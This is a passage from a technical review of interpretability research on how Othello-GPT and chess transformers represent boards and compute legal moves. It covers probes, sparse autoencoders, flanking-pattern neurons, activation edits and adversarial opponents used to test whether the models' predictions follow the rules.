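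Some autoencoder features seem to match legal moves. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained an Othello model with six layers and 1.2 million weights, then fitted a separate autoencoder to the output of each attention module and each MLP. Features in the early layers mostly describe the latest move, and those in the middle layers describe the contents of particular squares. Many features in the last attention module indicate that a square is empty, and many in the last MLP indicate that a square is a legal move. The legal-move features also directly raise the model's score for the matching move.

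This order would be expected of a network that works out the board and then the legal moves. But He and colleagues give examples without saying how many squares have such a feature or how accurate the features are. They interpreted each feature from the 2,048 positions, out of 1.2 million, in which it was most active. Those positions can show that a square is usually legal when the feature is very active, but not that the feature is active whenever the square is legal. About 75% of the features in each autoencoder were almost never active, which the researchers attribute to their training settings. The legal-move features are also in the last layer, where legality has to be readable anyway.

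Karvonen and colleagues also noticed features for legal squares in their autoencoders, and for chess they measured how well the features match. The best single feature for each square a player could move to had an average F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.45 for an autoencoder on random weights. Combining all the features that were at least 95% precise for a given square gave 0.66, compared with 0.36 on random weights. Both are well below the linear probe's 0.92, so the activations contain the information, but it isn't cleanly separated into one feature per square.

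Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, looked for features that follow simple rules in a six-layer model of 6×6 Othello. He fitted a decision tree to each feature, using about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game. The trees predicted 35.8% of the residual-stream features almost perfectly (an F1 above 0.99) in the first layer, but only 6.8% in the last. For MLP features, the share fell from 58.1% to 1.8%.

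The trees may have missed clear features for legal moves in the last layer, because the facts available to them covered the number of legal moves and how they were spread over the board, but apparently not whether each particular square was legal. To work that out from the contents of individual squares, a tree would have to check for flanking in up to eight directions, so it would have to be very large. Zhang concludes that the choice of facts is the main obstacle. One feature he identifies concerns the set of legal moves as a whole. It is active near the end of the game, when at least 28 discs are on the board and fewer than three moves are legal, and the tree predicts it with an F1 of 0.96.

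Research on stronger chess networks has mostly focused on questions other than how they represent legal moves. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), for example, breaks down the layers of Leela Chess Zero into sparse features and uses them to trace the tactics behind the moves it chooses. Leela also receives the board as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the position from a list of moves.

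## How the network gets from discs to legal moves

Probes can recover the board from Othello-GPT's activations, but they don't show how the network computes the legal moves. To find out, researchers have examined its attention heads and individual neurons. Each layer's MLP has 2,048 neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a function much like ReLU, and uses the output to scale a fixed vector, which it adds to the residual stream. A single neuron can therefore respond to one arrangement of discs and raise or lower the score of one move.

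### Marking squares as taken

The easiest condition to trace is that a move must go to an empty square. Nanda and colleagues found that the first layer's attention heads already supply nearly all the information about which squares are empty, by marking each earlier move at later positions in the move sequence.

In the first layer, two heads attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and three attend only to the opponent's. According to the research note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, the embedding marks the square that a player has just taken, and some first-layer heads pass this mark to later positions. One head mainly carries the previous move, and another the move before that.

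In his smaller Othello model, Zhang found that predictions depend on this kind of signal. One first-layer feature stays active until a player moves to a particular square. When he set it to zero at one point in a game, the model's probability for that square fell from 40.5% to 21.4%. He made all of his edits in a single game, so they don't show how large the effect usually is.

### Legal moves emerge layer by layer

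Flanking takes more layers to compute. Nanda and colleagues applied the logit lens to Othello-GPT and checked whether the top-ranked move was legal at each stage. It was illegal 21.5% of the time after the first layer, 4.9% after the fifth, 1.5% after the sixth and 0.4% after the seventh. Each of the first few layers reduces the errors by about a third, but the sixth and seventh each reduce them by more than two thirds. (Much of this research counts layers from 0, so its "layer 7" is the eighth and last.)

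*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) discusses a 2024 project in which student researchers in a training programme created by Neel Nanda used the logit lens to follow individual squares. The scores of legal moves rose gradually and those of illegal moves fell, but illegal squares next to a disc scored higher than other illegal squares. For example, after Black opens with C5, D6 is next to a disc but illegal for White.

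The students suspect the network has learned that a legal move must be next to an occupied square, which is necessary but not sufficient. That rule would be a sensible first estimate before the network has computed who owns each disc. It also helps explain why the network's top choice after one layer is already legal nearly four times in five.

### The lines that make a move legal

The students then looked for neurons that detect flanking. They defined a pattern as an empty square, a run of opposing discs and one of the player's own discs, all in a line. For example, after Black opens with C5, White can play C6 because of the first of these patterns:

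| C6 | D5 | E4 | F3 | G2 | H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | theirs | **mine** | any | any | any |
| empty | theirs | theirs | **mine** | any | any |
| empty | theirs | theirs | theirs | **mine** | any |
| empty | theirs | theirs | theirs | theirs | **mine** |

C6 has 17 patterns over all eight directions, and a move there is legal if at least one of them is on the board. A neuron can detect the first pattern by computing

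ReLU(e + t + m − 2)

where e is 1 if C6 is empty, t is 1 if D5 is "theirs", m is 1 if E4 is "mine", and each is otherwise 0. The result is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 if any fails. With other weights, the same neuron could detect both of the first two patterns. Because of the relative encoding, it would also work for both players.

The students count 1,036 patterns on the whole board. The two ends of a pattern determine the rest of it and must be at least two squares apart, so a line of L squares contains

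(L − 1)(L − 2)

patterns, counting both directions. Each row and column has 42, which makes 672, and the diagonals add 364. However, 76 of the 1,036 patterns start from one of the four centre squares, which are never empty, so only 960 can make a move legal.

On 60,000 boards, 610 of Othello-GPT's 16,384 MLP neurons each detect a group of patterns with an F1 above 0.99. Such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers cover 75.2% of all patterns, or 90.6% with an F1 threshold of 0.9. If the total includes the impossible patterns, the neurons cover about 81% and 98% of the possible ones.

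The students matched each neuron to whichever group of patterns it fitted, which allows some flexibility, but an F1 above 0.99 would be hard to reach by luck. A more important limitation is that they kept only neurons whose patterns all make the same move legal. They did this to exclude neurons that are always active, which would trivially match the set of all patterns, but it also means their search could not have found a neuron that detects flanking for several squares.

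### Switching off the pattern neurons

To test whether the network uses these neurons, the students removed the neurons' output in positions that contained the matching patterns. In the fourth to seventh layers, this lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5 percentage points on average and raised the probability of each of the other squares by 0.03 points. The increase adds little information, because probabilities must sum to one, and 1.5 points spread over about 60 other outputs is 0.025 points each.

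In the last layer, removing a pattern neuron instead raised the probability of its move by 15 points. These neurons detect the same kind of pattern, but they strongly lower the score of the move the pattern makes legal.

The students suggest that the training data explains why the network lowers the logits of legal moves. In random games, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability, however many lines make it legal. If each pattern added 2 to a move's logit, a move that flanks along three lines would get 6 and a move that flanks along one would get 2, so the first would be e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. The last layer could correct this by subtracting from the logits that earlier layers have pushed too high.

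The two effects differ greatly in size. If ten moves are legal and each has a probability of 10%, a drop to 8.5% changes the logit by about 0.18, while a rise to 25% changes it by about 1.1. The effect in the earlier layers may be small because several neurons detect the same pattern. It may also be small because the last layer pushes a move down less when the earlier layers have pushed it up less.

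### Decision trees that predict neurons

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extends this work to neurons that don't fit a list of patterns. The researchers trained a small decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the contents of every square, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. Each tree applied at most four yes-or-no tests in a row, such as whether D5 is "theirs". In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%.

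When the researchers replaced these rule-like neurons with the trees' predictions, Othello-GPT still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activation, the model's performance fell sharply. The drop was largest in the sixth and seventh layers, where the logit lens also shows the fastest improvement.

A more specific experiment tested whether the neurons respond to particular lines. For each square, the researchers chose two patterns of three squares, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They then removed the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, and compared positions in which only that pattern was present with positions in which only the other was. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the middle 4×4:

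| Effect on the move | Matching pattern present | Other pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average drop in probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The last row has the widest gap, a factor of ten, but describes a rare outcome. In about two thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability even after the researchers removed the neurons for the line that was present. The legal moves still filled the top ranks 99.8% of the time. The researchers conclude that the trees describe real causes of the network's predictions, but that other mechanisms must also contribute.

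Removing the neurons for one line also lowered the move's probability in the control column, where a different line was present, but by half as much. This would be expected if many of the neurons detect several patterns for the same square, as the students found. Such a neuron is closer to a partial detector for "C6 is legal" than to a detector for one particular diagonal.

### Working out who owns each disc

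Pattern neurons depend on which discs are "mine" and which are "theirs", and the network seems to compute this less exactly. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, another research note, traces one small circuit. If the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in the second layer shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

In this circuit, a first-layer neuron blocks the second-layer neuron unless B4 appeared earlier in the game, in which case attention heads switch off the blocking neuron. The rule makes sense because an opponent who plays A4 and flanks B4 and C4 must also own D4. But if the move flanked discs along a different line, the rule can give the wrong owner for a disc, and later layers then correct the error. The rule applies only to these squares, so the network would need other neurons to do the same for the next column.

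The note hypothesizes that the network builds its whole board from many circuits like this one. A later bachelor's thesis project on the same network produced evidence partly against this. The student first found neurons that seemed to respond when a move flips a particular run of discs. He then listed rules of this form and matched neurons to them. For each move, he kept only the neurons whose rules applied and fixed all the others in the layer at their average activation. If the matched neurons were responsible for flipping discs, the layer should still have flipped the right ones. It did no better than when he fixed every neuron at its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that he kept a large share of them.

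He calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow readable rules, since he tested only one family of rules. The result also doesn't contradict the results for pattern neurons, because neurons can contribute to a computation without being enough to perform it. He tested whether a few neurons are enough to compute flips, while the earlier experiments tested whether removing a few neurons changes the predicted moves.

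The same project suggests a more systematic method for tracking the discs. Most attention heads attend to moves that are either an even or an odd number of moves back. A disc that was "mine" one move ago is now "theirs" unless it flipped, so the odd heads have to swap the labels they copy, while the even heads can keep them. The heads also give more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square. Together they compute a weighted average of the disc's owner over roughly the last ten moves, and the MLP then updates this average for the latest flips.

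A simple model of this process agreed with the real attention output on 81.8% of occupied squares, and on up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move number and square. Each layer can use the previous layer's estimate of earlier boards, so the board should stay accurate further into the game with each layer. The thesis project did find that, in every layer, the board is very accurate up to some move and less accurate after that. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites this mechanism as one its decision trees can't capture.

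In another experiment from the thesis project, the student removed everything that the second to seventh layers had added to the vector at the current position, except what the last layer's attention could retrieve. The top-ranked move was then illegal only 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% for the intact network. So the pattern neurons' direct effect on the output isn't essential, although the last layer's attention may still carry their results.

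### Legal moves before the board

If the network always computed the board first, the correct board should appear no later than the layer where the correct legal moves appear. Nanda and colleagues tested this by comparing the first layer at which their probe classified all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the logit lens ranked all the legal moves above the illegal ones. From about move 30, the legal moves often came first, increasingly so as the game went on.

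Requiring a perfect board may be too strict, since many squares don't affect the next move. The researchers repeated the test with boards that were 90% correct, and again with only the squares that make each move legal. Late in the game, the legal moves still often came first.

They suggest that the network may use shortcuts late in the game, when it is more likely that every empty square is a legal move. Simple arithmetic supports this. With 40 empty squares and ten legal moves, a random choice of ten empty squares would be exactly right less than once in 800 million tries. With five empty squares and four legal moves, a random choice of four would be right one time in five. The network has already identified the empty squares in its first layer, so late in the game it has few left to rule out. The students also found neurons that respond mainly to the move number, which could help the network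 adjust its predictions during the game.

The comparison is also biased towards finding the board first. Nanda and colleagues trained a new probe for each layer, whereas the logit lens uses an output matrix that the network learned only for its last layer. Probes trained on each layer to detect legal moves might find them even earlier.

Late in the game, the probe fails to find a correct board at any layer in a growing share of positions. The probe's labels are wrong after a forfeited turn, which may cause some of these failures, but wrong labels can't explain cases where the correct board appears after the legal moves.

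Editing the network's internal board after move 30 still changes the moves it predicts, so shortcuts don't fully replace the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may contain several circuits for finding legal moves, or that it may compute a rough answer in early layers and use the board to refine it later. The pattern neurons suggest a third possibility. Each pattern depends only on the squares along one line, so the network could identify a legal move once it has computed who owns the discs on that line, even if it hasn't finished the rest of the board.

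### Is it a bag of heuristics?

The students concluded that Othello-GPT probably uses a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb, each for a small part of the board. They couldn't rule out that it also uses a single concise algorithm. Their evidence includes the neurons themselves and the way the network's representation of a square shifts back and forth between layers, as if different rules were overriding one another. They also suggest that the network's occasional illegal moves could come from rare positions in which the rules fail.

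Mitchell argues that, if this is right, the network lacks the kind of world model people have. In her view, a world model should be abstract and easy to use, and should also have a causal effect on behaviour. She compares Othello-GPT to Ptolemy's system of epicycles, which predicted the positions of planets fairly well without a simple account of how they move. She adds that a bag of heuristics couldn't easily adapt to a new situation, such as Othello on a 10×10 board.

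Online commenters on the students' findings replied that a correct algorithm might look much the same. An ordinary program checks for flanking with a loop, which runs the same few instructions for each square and direction. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and must do these checks in parallel. If someone unrolled the loop into such a network, each neuron would perform one small local check, and the loop would no longer be visible.

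One reader suggested that approximate rules for tracking the board may be close to the best the network can do in eight layers, because it can't update a finished board after each move and has to work from unfinished versions of earlier boards.

This reply is stronger for legal moves than for the board. The 960 patterns are the flanking rule written out in full for an 8×8 board. A network that detected all of them and checked that it had the right player would apply the rule exactly, so calling its detectors heuristics would be misleading. But the rule about A4, B4 and C4 is sometimes false, and the network needs other rules to correct it. "Heuristics" therefore reasonably describes how Othello-GPT estimates who owns the discs, and perhaps its late-game shortcuts, but it describes the pattern neurons poorly.

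Mitchell's 10×10 example doesn't distinguish between the two views either. Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares, so it couldn't play on a larger board even if its weights implemented the rules perfectly.

### One rule or many detectors

The dispute affects what it would mean for the network to represent legality. If the network has one or more detectors for each square, it computes "C6 is legal" and "E3 is legal" with separate neurons, so finding the detectors for C6 would tell a researcher little about how it handles E3. If it has a general notion of legality, some shared component should apply the same test to different squares.

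The evidence favours separate detectors, but the network's design makes them almost inevitable. The vector at each position contains the whole board, and the MLP cannot apply one set of weights to each square in turn, so even a perfect implementation of the rule would need a copy for every square. The output also requires a separate score for each move. It would be more useful to know whether the copies share any structure or whether the network learned each one from scratch.

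In the networks that Chawla and colleagues trained on two games at once, a shared component can control many squares. In the network trained on ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, an MLP in the fourth layer detects squares whose contents would differ between the games. One attention head in the fifth layer passes this information to that layer's MLP, which uses it. When the researchers disabled this path, the network still placed 96.4% of its probability on valid moves, but the probability on moves valid only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%.

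The two games have the same rule for which moves are legal and differ only in which discs flip, so this path doesn't select between two legality rules. The network could use the same pattern neurons for both games and change only the board they respond to. DelFlank is a better test because its legality rule is different, requiring a neighbouring disc instead of flanking. A single edit to the second or third layer shifted predictions strongly towards moves legal in DelFlank, especially early in the game. One direction in the activations can therefore change which rule the network applies for the whole board, even if separate neurons check each square.

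A more direct test would be to train a network without one of the 960 patterns, such as a long diagonal that ends at A1, and show it a position in which only that pattern makes A1 legal. A network that learned each detector separately should treat the move as illegal, while one whose detectors share structure might predict it correctly. The researchers would have to remove every game in which the pattern appears, even if no player uses it, because the network could otherwise learn from the unused cases that the move is illegal. The version of Othello-GPT trained without C5 openings doesn't test this, since the remaining games still contain the same patterns.

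## Whether predictions depend on the board that probes read

Linear probes recover an accurate board from Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT, but the networks might still find legal moves in some other way. Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* gives an example where high probe accuracy did not mean that the network relied fully on what the probe read. Baldwin trained an Othello network on games in which each player preferred moves near one corner of the board. A probe identified the preferred corner with 99% accuracy, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction for another corner only partly changed the network's move predictions. The board alone could account for much of the probe's accuracy, because discs pile up near the preferred corner. A probe on a network trained without any such preference still reached 93%.

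To test whether a network uses the board, researchers edit its activations while it runs so that the probe decodes a different board. They then check whether the network predicts the legal moves on that board.

### Changing a disc in Othello

Suppose Black opens with C5 and a researcher edits the activations until the probe reads a white disc on D5 instead of a black one. White's legal moves on the altered board are B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5, as in the earlier example of a misread disc. If the network uses its internal board to predict moves, these should become its top five predictions. If it uses the move list in some other way, it should still give a high probability to C6, which is legal only on the real board, because the list hasn't changed.

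Li and colleagues made such edits with their nonlinear probe, by repeatedly adjusting the activation x to reduce the probe's loss L against the altered board:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here α sets the size of each adjustment. The calculation uses only the probe, so it contains no information about which moves ought to follow. Nanda and colleagues replaced it with a single addition:

x′ = x + αp

where p is the linear probe's direction for the new label, such as "mine on D5".

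Both groups scored their edits with the top-N measure, which counts illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, judged by the rules on the altered board. The table gives the average number of errors per position. The rows for reachable and unreachable boards come from Li and colleagues, and the rest come from Nanda and colleagues.

| Edit | No edit | Gradient method | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
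| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Change colour, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 | – |
| Change colour, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 | – |
| Change colour, after move 30 | 1.99 | – | 0.11 |
| Undo the latest flip of a disc | 1.69 | – | 0.49 |

These errors come in pairs, because each illegal move in the top N takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94% of positions had no errors at all, and an average of 0.02 means that at least 99% had none.

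The unreachable boards are ones that no legal game can produce. In the D5 example, White has two of the five discs, but five discs means that only one move has been played, and every opening move leaves White with one disc. A network that had memorised which moves follow from which boards couldn't use that memory to predict moves on these boards. The low error rate fits the pattern neurons described earlier, since each depends on a single line of squares and doesn't require the rest of the board to be possible.

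For the last row, Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for a disc that the latest move had flipped. The predictions moved most of the way towards those for a board where that disc had not been flipped. So the flip signal also affects the predicted moves, though less cleanly than the board directions do.

Lee and colleagues counted a move as predicted if the network gave it a probability above 1%. This test doesn't supply N, the number of legal moves, so the network had to get that number right as well as the order of the moves. Errors were close to zero for both linear and tensor product probes, even when the researchers changed several squares at once. But they tried ten edit strengths for each changed square on every test position, so these errors are a best case.

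Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. When a move flanked several discs in a line, only the nearest one mattered, which follows from the rules of Othello. For example, if D5 and E4 are "theirs" and F3 is "mine", White can play C6. Changing E4 to "mine" leaves a shorter run that still makes C6 legal, but changing D5 to "mine" leaves no discs to flank along that line. In the championship version of the network, many other squares mattered too, as expected of a model that predicts skilled play.

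### Why the choice of layer matters

Li and colleagues edited only the vector for the latest move and got the best results by starting at the fourth layer and repeating the edit at every later one. A single edit may not last, because attention keeps bringing in information from the vectors for earlier moves, which still reflect the real game. In one case, after they changed the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, the probe read its original colour again after the sixth. The change lasted when they repeated the edit in later layers.

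Edits confined to the deepest layers failed for a different reason. The probe decoded the altered board, but too few layers remained to compute new moves from it. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers before the predictions changed.

Baldwin needed to change only one layer in some cases, and he also tried replacing the whole board at once. He worked backwards from the probe's weights to calculate an activation vector for a board from a different game, then overwrote the network's entire vector with it. Over about 28,000 replacements, the predictions matched the new board best when he made the change after the fourth or fifth layer. The later layers mostly restored the real board if he made the change earlier, and the new vector lacked other information that the network needed to find legal moves if he made it later. The probe was most accurate at the sixth layer, so changing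 the board does not necessarily have the most effect at the layer where it is easiest to read.

Edits can also change more than the researcher intends. In one of Baldwin's examples, changing A1 from white to black should not have affected the legal moves. But the directions for A1 and B2 overlap, so the edit also changed B2, and the network gave a low probability to B4, a legal move that depended on B2. This prediction matched the board that the probe read after the edit rather than the intended board.

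Baldwin also edited the network's representation of whose turn it was. After he pushed an early layer towards "black to play", the following layers rebuilt the board from the other player's point of view, with a few mistakes. In one position, the network then predicted nearly all of Black's legal moves, along with two illegal ones that matched the mistakes on the rebuilt board.

### Removing a piece in chess

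Karvonen tested Chess-GPT by deleting a piece that the model was about to move. If the model wanted to advance the pawn on c2, for example, he subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations and left the move list alone. He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked them against both the real board and the board without the piece:

| Model | Legal on the real board | Legal on the altered board |
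|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

This test is easier to pass than the one for Othello. Most moves by other pieces stay legal when one piece disappears, so an edit that merely discouraged the model from moving the c2 pawn would also score well on the altered board. But such an edit wouldn't produce moves that are illegal on the real board, and Karvonen's did. For the 16-layer model, the rate on the altered board was higher than the rate on the real board by

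92.0 − 85.4 = 6.6 percentage points

so at least 6.6% of the sampled moves were legal only without the deleted piece. A queen moving to c2 is one example. For the 8-layer model, the figure is at least 8.6%. In those cases, the model treated the square as empty.

The edit is still imperfect. In Karvonen's example, deleting the c2 pawn also made the other pawns less distinct on the board that the probe read. When he tried a range of edit strengths for each move, at least one gave legal moves about 98% of the time, but this method picks the strength after seeing the result.

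Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer model. These are the shares of moves that were legal on the altered board:

| Layer edited | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Editing the fifth layer alone works nearly as well as editing several layers together. Editing only the last layer gives about the same result as no edit, and editing only the first gives a much worse one, probably because a strong edit so early disrupts everything that follows.

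### Measuring the probability on legal moves

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) ran a similar test on a 12-layer chess model trained on 94 million human games. They measured legal move probability mass, the total probability that the model gives to tokens that could form part of a legal move.

Without an edit, the model put 99.7% of its probability on tokens that were legal on the real board, and 41.0% on tokens that would be legal if the piece it was most likely to move were missing. Subtracting the linear probe's direction for that piece from the model's activations raised the second figure to 88.8%, averaged over nearly 500,000 edits. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the direction of the edit matters, not just its size. The model's top choice stayed the same after 98.75%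 of random edits, but after only 0.05% of probe edits.

Davis and colleagues repeated the test with directions obtained in two ways from sparse autoencoders. They report success rates of 88% for linear probes and 41% for autoencoders, but these figures are average probabilities, not shares of edits that worked. The model also scores 41% with no edit, so the autoencoders' improvement, though statistically significant, was too small to matter. Probes on the autoencoder's features were also worse at reading the board, with at most 88% accuracy compared with 95% for the linear probe. The researchers suggest that an autoencoder trained to rebuild activations need not separate them into pieces and squares. The poor result is therefore evidence against these autoencoders as editing tools, not against the board's role in the predictions.

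In one example, the researchers added pieces to the model's internal board as well as removing them. After the moves e4 d5, the model gave 75.8% of its probability to moving the e4 pawn, which could capture on d5. The researchers then edited the activations as if Black had played e5 instead, by moving two black pawns there. The e4 pawn had no legal moves on the edited board, and the model gave almost no probability to moving it and 76% to moving the d2 pawn.

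The strength of an edit needs care. In Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, a well-chosen strength put about 92% of the probability on legal tokens, but only a narrow range worked, and it shifted as the game went on. The best strength after x moves was roughly

0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ

so the first move needed a much stronger push than later ones. A failed edit may therefore mean that the researcher pushed too hard or too gently, and not that the network ignores the board.

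### Opponents that provoke illegal moves

By contrast, Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, concluded that the boards read by probes play no causal role in the predictions of most of their models. They trained 24 chess models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training methods. Three datasets contain random games, and three contain games by people or chess engines. Two of the methods train the model to predict the next token, with or without a board probe trained at the same time. The other two change the training target from the next token to an equal probability for every legal option.

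They mainly asked whether the models are sound, meaning that a model's top choice is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves. To look for counterexamples, they had an opponent play White against each model, making only legal moves and starting from 1,000 openings taken from the model's training games. In the most effective attack, the opponent plays the move after which the model gives the highest probability to a single illegal reply. In another, it plays the move that most increases the board probe's error. The opponent wins if the model replies illegally or wrongly predicts that the game is over.

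The table shows how often three opponents succeeded against four of the models trained on next tokens. Some figures for human games are approximate because they come from reported differences.

| Training data | Legal moves in ordinary games | Random opponent | Board-probe attack | Illegal-move attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random games | 99.86% | 67.3% | 54.1% | 97.2% |
| The same, with a board probe | 99.85% | 69.9% | 52.8% | 97.6% |
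| 16 million human games | 99.85% | 10.7% | about 6% | about 39% |
| The same, with a board probe | 99.83% | 7.5% | about 5% | about 35% |

None of the 24 models is sound, and a legal-move rate above 99.7% gives little protection against an opponent that searches for mistakes. But a high success rate doesn't require a badly flawed model. Against the first model in the table, the illegal-move attack lasted about 51 moves on average, of which about 26 were White's. If White had 30 options each time, the attacker examined about 780 positions. At an error rate of 0.14%, the chance that at least one of them would produce an error is

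1 − 0.9986⁷⁸⁰ ≈ 66%

even if the errors were scattered at random. The attack also leads into unusual positions, where errors should be more common.

The total of 97.2% also mixes two kinds of failure. The model made an illegal move in 44.5% of games and wrongly predicted the end of the game in 50.2%. Predicting the end too early breaks the rules, but it is weak evidence of whether the model knows how the pieces move.

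Many failures of the models trained on every legal option also occur because games run longer than any in training. One such model, trained on human games, chose legal moves 99.98% of the time in ordinary games, yet lost 91.4% of its games against a random opponent. These games lasted about 132 moves after the opening, and no training game was longer than 150. Balogh and Jelasity found that such models suddenly become unreliable beyond that length. The models learn a separate vector for each place in the sequence, so the vectors for places that never occurred in training remain untrained.

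The models trained on human games look much more robust in the table, but their robustness depends on familiar openings. When Balogh and Jelasity began games with 20 random legal moves, the illegal-move attack's success rate against the human-game model rose from about 39% to 66.7%. It reached 78.5% after 40 random moves and 86.4% after 60. They explain that a model trained on skilled play steers games back towards positions like those in its training data, which hides gaps in its knowledge of the rules.

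### The case against the board probe

Balogh and Jelasity offer evidence that the models' predictions don't depend on the board that a probe reads. The board-probe attack succeeded less often than random play against all four models in the table, although it made the probe less accurate. Training with a board probe made the probe almost perfect but hardly changed how often the models made illegal moves.

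The researchers also compared two gradients at the last layer. These give the directions in which a small change to the activation would most increase the board probe's loss and the next-token loss. The researchers expected the directions to be similar if the probe's output and the next-token prediction relied on the same information. A cosine distance of 1 means that the directions are perpendicular, and the average distance was between 0.966 and 1.000 in all 24 models.

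If a model relied on the wrong board that the probe reads after the board-probe attack, it might choose moves that are legal on that board but illegal on the real one. Balogh and Jelasity measured how often the attack's illegal moves are of this kind, but they define the ratio in two opposite ways. The caption of their table defines it as the share of illegal moves that are legal on the probe's board, and the main text defines it as the share that are illegal there too. They argue that low values show a weak link between the board and the predictions, which fits only the caption's definition. Under the main text's definition, a low ratio would mean that most of the illegal moves are legal on the probe's board, which would be evidence for the link.

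Under the caption's definition, 14.4% of these illegal moves were legal on the probe's board for the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, and 19.3% were for the one trained on human games. For the models trained on 500,000 games, the values range from 25.8% to 57.5%, which is not obviously low. A randomly chosen illegal move would seldom be legal on a nearly correct board, but some of these probes misread about ten squares per board, and that many errors make more moves legal by chance. The ratio needs a baseline, such as how often an illegal move that the model didn't choose would be legal on the same board.

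### Whether the results conflict

Balogh and Jelasity attached all their probes to the last layer. The edit experiments suggest that changing the board there should have little effect. After Karvonen edited the last layer, 42.5% of moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 41.0% without an edit and 85.5% after the same kind of edit at the fifth layer. By the last layer, a network should have finished using the board to find its moves. A copy of the board may remain, but only the output matrix comes after that layer.

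The probe's position also explains why training with it might not help. A network can do well on a last-layer probe by storing a clear board in directions that the output matrix doesn't use, without computing the board earlier or using it to choose moves. A probe on a middle layer would be a fairer test, because later layers could then use the improved board.

The gradients have the same limitation. Imagine a network that computes the board in its fourth layer, finds the legal moves from it in the next few layers, and keeps the board and the move scores in perpendicular directions at the end. The two gradients at the last layer could then be perpendicular, even though every prediction came from the board. Directions in a space this large are also nearly perpendicular by default. For two random directions in 768 dimensions, cosine similarity typically differs from zero by about

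1/√768 ≈ 0.036

The reported distances correspond to average similarities between 0 and 0.034. An average over 10,000 games should be closer to zero than the similarity of a single random pair, so the larger values may reflect a slight real alignment. Either way, the measurement can't distinguish a network that ignores the board from one that has finished using it.

The probes also encode pieces differently. Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces by colour and used one probe for both players' turns. Karvonen trained separate probes for White's and Black's moves, and Davis and colleagues trained one for each stage of a move, so for any given probe, a piece's colour always showed whether it belonged to the player to move. Before joint training, the last-layer probes classified 95.5% of squares correctly for the model trained on 10 million random games and 97.0% for the one trained on human games.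 On squares where a piece stood or the probe predicted one, accuracy was only 88.1% and 91.8%. An attack on such a probe may find positions that the probe misclassifies even though the middle layers still represent the board correctly.

The board-probe attack is also less feeble than its overall success rate suggests. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, it provoked an illegal move in 13.4% of games, compared with 9.3% for a random opponent, which did better overall only through other kinds of failure. Games against the board-probe attack were also much shorter, at 43.9 moves on average compared with 106.5. The rates per move are therefore

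0.134 / 43.9 ≈ 0.31%

for the board-probe attack and

0.093 / 106.5 ≈ 0.09%

for random moves, a ratio of about 3.5. In the next-token models trained on smaller sets of random games, the ratio is between 2 and 3.4. So positions that mislead the probe do tend to produce more illegal moves. This doesn't prove that the wrong board causes them, because an unusual position could confuse the probe and the model separately.

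The soundness results, by contrast, are consistent with the edit experiments, because a model can choose its moves from an internal board and still apply a rule wrongly in rare positions. When Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors, two of the most common kinds were attempts to move a piece that couldn't move, perhaps because of a check, and a mixed group that includes jumping over pieces and illegal castling. The illegal-move attack produced more of these rule errors than the other attacks. The chess transformer that Mészáros and colleagues gave the full board also made illegal moves with pinned pieces, so a correct board isn't enough to prevent such mistakes.

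The evidence from the last layer doesn't establish the claim that the board has no causal role, and the closest existing test suggests that it has one. Davis and colleagues edited a model that has the same number of layers and the same vector size as the 24 models, splits moves into squares in the same way, and also learned from human games on Lichess. It would be surprising if their edits worked on that model but not on the most similar of the 24. It is less clear whether such edits would work on the models trained on random games, because nobody has published edits of a chess model trained that way.

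### An experiment that could decide

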